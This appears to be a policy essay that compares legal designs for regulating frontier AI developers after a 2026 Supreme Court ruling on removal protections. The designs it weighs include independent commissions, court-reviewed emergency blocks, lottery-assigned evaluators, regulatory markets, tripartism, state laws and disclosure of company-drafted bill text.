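In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any such failing. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officers who use it.

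The ruling would apply to almost any commission able to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), lists what the Court counts as executive power: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them in-house and suing them on behalf of the United States. A commission that licensed frontier models or ordered one off the market would be exercising these powers.

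The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it let Fed governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her post while her case continues. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, the exception depends on a tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy, dating to the country's first national banks. An AI commission has no comparable history.

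Congress can still write rules about how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Suppose the president's party holds three of a commission's five seats, and blocking a model takes four votes. A president who wanted to punish Anthropic would need a vote from the other party. But he could dismiss both minority members, as Trump did at the FTC. If the law still required four votes, the remaining three members could block nothing, including a dangerous model from a company the president liked. If the law counted only the members in office, they could block any model. The Senate could refuse to confirm the president's replacements, but that would only prolong the vacancies.

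A voting rule can therefore stop a vindictive order, but it also gives a president who wants no regulation an easy way to block it. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) already advises companies to plan for agencies that stall for lack of a quorum.

A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to removal protection, because the Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power. It might lose that claim if it could force developers to hand over their models. Congress would also take a risk by protecting a body with stronger powers. Paul Weiss expects companies to challenge an agency's actions by arguing that its structure is unlawful, and a developer could use the same argument against an order to withdraw a dangerous model.

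### Blocking first, with a deadline in court

Officials could suspend a model immediately, but the order would expire unless a judge confirmed it within, say, 14 days. Anthropic's June framework described a version of this. The July FRONTIER Act also lets officials act first, but its provisional order lasts up to 45 days and the developer has to contest it.

A slow court keeps the model off the market in the version where the developer must sue, but lets it return in the version where the government must seek confirmation. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $6.2 billion in sales over 45 days off the market and $1.9 billion over 14.

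Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side first, and these normally expire within 14 days. Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures against Anthropic, so the deadline is tight but not unrealistic. On technical questions, the judge would also need an expert hired by neither side.

This design restrains an official who acts out of spite but not one who never acts, because a court would have no order to review. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring evaluators to send their warnings to several offices at once. According to DLA Piper, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required evaluators to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the US attorney general and state attorneys general. If the Commerce Secretary ignored the finding, the attorneys general would still know about it.

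### Evaluators whom the developer neither picks nor pays

An agency could license evaluators, assign them to developers by lottery and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. An evaluator would not lose its next contract over a harsh report, because the developer would have no say in who got it. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully under a similar system. The lottery would also give some protection to a company that officials disliked, since they could not send it the harshest evaluator every year.

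The levy need not be large. At 0.5% of AI development spending, a company that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would pay about $17 million a year. Congress should set the rate by formula, because officials who could change it each year could cut the evaluators' funding or threaten to.

The United States has tried part of this design. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies fund it through a fee based mainly on their market value. The board is a precedent for the levy but not for the lottery, because each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

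The board's history also shows that a levy can fail to secure independence. From 2015 the accounting firm KPMG recruited board staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One board employee leaked information while seeking a job at KPMG, which paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Karpf expects poorly paid evaluators to seek jobs at Anthropic similarly. A levy could fund better salaries, and the law could make evaluators wait a few years before joining a developer they had assessed.

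The other weakness is political control. The Securities and Exchange Commission can dismiss the board's members at will, and it removed the chairman in June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office. A hostile administration could similarly replace whoever licenses AI evaluators and approve only its allies, so the lottery would be limited to them. Published criteria and a right to appeal a refused licence would help.

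A lottery also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can test a frontier model competently, each developer will keep being assigned the same three, and each change of evaluator will require months of learning. Assignments of two or three years, with no immediate renewal, seem a reasonable compromise.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, which could write requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations. Governments would audit the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short.

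Regulatory markets are meant to fix two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements, but if they leave this to industry, companies end up making value judgments that belong to the public. Elected governments would instead choose the goals, and specialists would compete to find the best methods of meeting them.

Clark and Hadfield first circulated the proposal in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. His job at Anthropic is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but it was not written to suit the company. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) already made the government licence depend on results. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in 2026 kept the private evaluators but dropped the licence, which is the part of Clark's design that protects the public.

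Developers choose their regulator in this market, so regulators have a reason to be lenient, and only the government's audit of outcomes prevents leniency. That audit works for common harms like fraudulent bank transactions, but there may be almost no data on catastrophes. Suppose a careless regulator allows a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careful one allows 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the careless regulator and 99% under the careful one. A government that initially thought a regulator was 50% likely to be careless would still think it 48% likely after those ten years. The government would have to judge regulators by how well they found planted flaws or predicted near misses.

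How the government pays regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory model of these markets, compares paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour with paying them unless they miss something they should have found. It favours the second scheme, because under the first, companies learn to behave just well enough that looking harder is no longer worth the regulators' effort. The paper also raises the question of whether new private regulators could survive without AI companies buying them, which a law could forbid.

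A regulatory market does little to protect a developer from a vindictive government, because the government still decides who gets a licence. Having several regulators helps a developer only if officials cannot cut it off from all of them.

### Giving public-interest groups the regulator's file

In *Tripartism*, first published in 1991, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm cooperate also let the firm capture the regulator. The usual remedies for capture are to rotate an agency's staff, limit officials' discretion or have one agency oversee many industries, but each of these makes cooperation harder.

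Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which adds a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm. The group sees the same information as the regulator, takes part in its negotiations with the firm, and has the same power to sue the firm. A firm then gains less from winning over an official. If leniency is worth $100 million to the firm, but there is a 70% chance that the group will sue successfully anyway, the official's favour is worth only $30 million. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable, so the group is meant to prevent the harmful forms without ending all goodwill between regulator and firm.

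Tripartism is mainly a remedy for lenient regulation, but giving an outside group access to the regulator's file could also expose a vindictive official. After the June directive against Anthropic's models, such a group could have checked whether officials had tried the same attack on competing models, and its findings would have been more credible than Anthropic's.

The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. That is too long when an AI model poses an immediate danger. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury to themselves, which is easier for someone who fishes in a polluted river than for someone who shares the whole country's risk from AI. Congress could instead let a group petition the regulator for an order and require the regulator to answer in writing within days.

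Choosing the group is difficult. A company and its competitors can each fund groups that share their views, as Anthropic did with its gift to Public First Action. Some material, such as test results on making viruses, could go only to a few people with security clearance. Letting other groups compete for the role every few years would limit the damage from a bad choice.

Critics doubt that the idea can work on this scale. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that interest groups exert influence more subtly than the idea allows for. *Empowering Stakeholders* finds that such collaboration needs at least local issues and groups willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not local, and the interested groups range from people who want to stop it to people who want to accelerate it. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, was more hopeful about countries whose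 governments lack capacity, where private groups can do work that the state cannot. An American AI agency with few specialists would also lack capacity, so the groups may be most useful as extra inspectors.

### State laws above a federal floor

If federal law sets only a minimum, a lenient Commerce Secretary can't stop Illinois from requiring audits or Massachusetts from requiring outside assessments. A state could also still create an AI board whose members its governor cannot dismiss at will. Congress has just lost the freedom to do the same at the federal level, but *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not those of governors. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately, so that official doesn't owe the job to the governor.

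Lobbying can weaken state laws too, as it did with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State officials can also be vindictive, and because developers release the same model everywhere, officials in a large state could harm a company almost as much as Washington could. No state law can prevent a federal official from using export controls or procurement law against a developer.

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's complaint about Massachusetts was that "fragmented oversight" would serve nobody well. States could address much of this complaint by accepting one another's evaluations, as Hadfield and Clark suggest countries do. A developer would then face one thorough assessment, and each state could still decide what to do about the results.

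Preemption looks less likely than it did in the summer. An attempt to add it to defence legislation failed, as the 2025 moratorium had. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Parekh points out that any federal bill still needs the signature of a president who has ordered his officials to curtail state AI laws.

### Safeguards in the federal bills

Every current federal bill leaves the decisive power with the Commerce Department, so each depends on what surrounds the Secretary.

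| Bill | Protection against leniency | Protection against a grudge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Evaluators can lose their licences for missing dangers, but states lose their stronger laws | Written findings, expiry dates and an expedited hearing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger state laws survive, but there are no binding federal standards | Outside verification gives a court something to compare with officials' reasons |
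| MONITOR Act | A model stays unreleased until officials approve it | Independent test results, though officials could still delay a decision |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability and stronger state laws | Depends mainly on the courts, since the evaluators also work for the government |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the MONITOR Act's licence differ mainly in who benefits when officials do nothing. Inaction under the emergency power helps a company with friends in office, while inaction under the licence lets an official hurt a company without signing an order that a judge could strike down. Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent this, but it could allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency was short of staff. A better rule would let the developer go to court once the deadline passed and require the agency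 to explain the delay.

The July FRONTIER Act does the most to restrain a hostile official, and the SAFE AI Act does the most to prevent leniency. SAFE's liability clause is valuable because injured people could sue under it without the Secretary's permission, though usually only after the harm has occurred. Congress could add FRONTIER's findings and expiry dates to SAFE without weakening its standards.

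### Amodei's five principles

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The table lists them beside what Anthropic has already done.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already | Extra cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports | Low |
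| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | Lets the nonprofit METR assess its models and practices | High |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access that employees have | Has begun to admit them | Low |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model can help to improve its successors | Waits 14 days | High |
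| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability unless safeguards have kept up | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Depends on who judges the safeguards |

The testing principle would bind Anthropic most. Parekh thinks the principle, combined with pacing, comes close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even when no disaster was imminent. The draft that Anthropic's staff showed to lawmakers in the autumn would have denied officials that power. Amodei asks for a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that is compatible with a strong regulator.

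The speed limit would also hurt Anthropic. METR reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times, and a long wait would take away that speedup, which the company relies on. Even if competitors had to wait too, investors who paid for rapid growth would get less of it.

A law requiring embedded evaluators would add little to what Anthropic has already promised, although it would stop the company from sending them away. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as his model, are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Embedded evaluators would bind the company only if they could trigger such penalties.

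Pacing could favour Anthropic. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. That is a good reason, but deciding whether safeguards have kept up takes judgment, whereas outsiders can measure computing power. A company with a large safety staff could expect to pass more easily than its competitors, and an official with a grudge could fail it anyway. Choosing evaluators by lottery would make capability thresholds much safer for everyone.

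*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. These steps cost money, but Anthropic calls them experiments and can end them. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published their own, which disclosed that they had paused training of their most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Amodei did name an enforcer, which counts in his favour, but Anthropic's lobbying on the SAFE AI Act, which already contains two of his principles, will be a better test.

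### Publishing who wrote the bill

The public learned what Anthropic had drafted only because Politico obtained a confidential copy, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies report what they spend and which bills they lobby on. They don't have to publish the text they give to lawmakers or name the offices that receive it.

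Congress could require a company to file any statutory text it proposes within a few days of handing it over, and to state whether an office had asked for it. A bill's sponsors could then publish which clauses came from outside and how they changed. Similar disclosure rules already apply at federal agencies. For many pending decisions at the Federal Communications Commission, people who lobby the commission must file a summary of what they said. Since 1993, an executive order has also required agencies to identify changes that White House reviewers requested in major rules.

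Such a record would supply evidence that the industry acted to move the policy, which is one of the things Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture. It would also have let critics check Amodei's account that congressional offices asked for the language. They could have compared the draft with Anthropic's published framework within days, while lawmakers were still considering the draft.

Companies would probably respond by putting less in writing or working through trade associations, so the rule should cover associations and detailed oral proposals. Publication could also show a hostile official who had asked Congress to limit his powers. The same register should therefore record what companies tell officials about their competitors' models. If it had existed in June, Anthropic could have learned who reported the flaw in Fable and what officials did to check it.

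### The designs compared

The lottery and levy are the best place to start, because every other design depends on evidence about a model, which is only as reliable as the evaluator who gathered it.

| Design | Against a lenient regulator | Against a vindictive regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Weak: the president can dismiss members or leave seats empty | Limited: a supermajority rule helps if it counts every seat |
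| Immediate block, then a court deadline | Weak unless other offices also receive the evaluator's warning | Strong against formal orders, weak against threats |
| Evaluators assigned by lottery and paid by levy | Strong if there are enough qualified evaluators | Moderate: officials may still control licences |
| Regulatory markets | Weak for rare disasters, better for harms that are easy to count | Weak: officials still decide who gets a licence |
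| Tripartism | Moderate: an informed group can act when officials don't | Limited: the group can expose unequal treatment but can't stop it |
| State laws above a federal floor | Strong where states have the will and the specialists | Weak: federal officials keep their other powers |
| Publishing company-drafted text | Moderate: shows who asked for a weaker clause | Limited, unless it also covers complaints about competitors |
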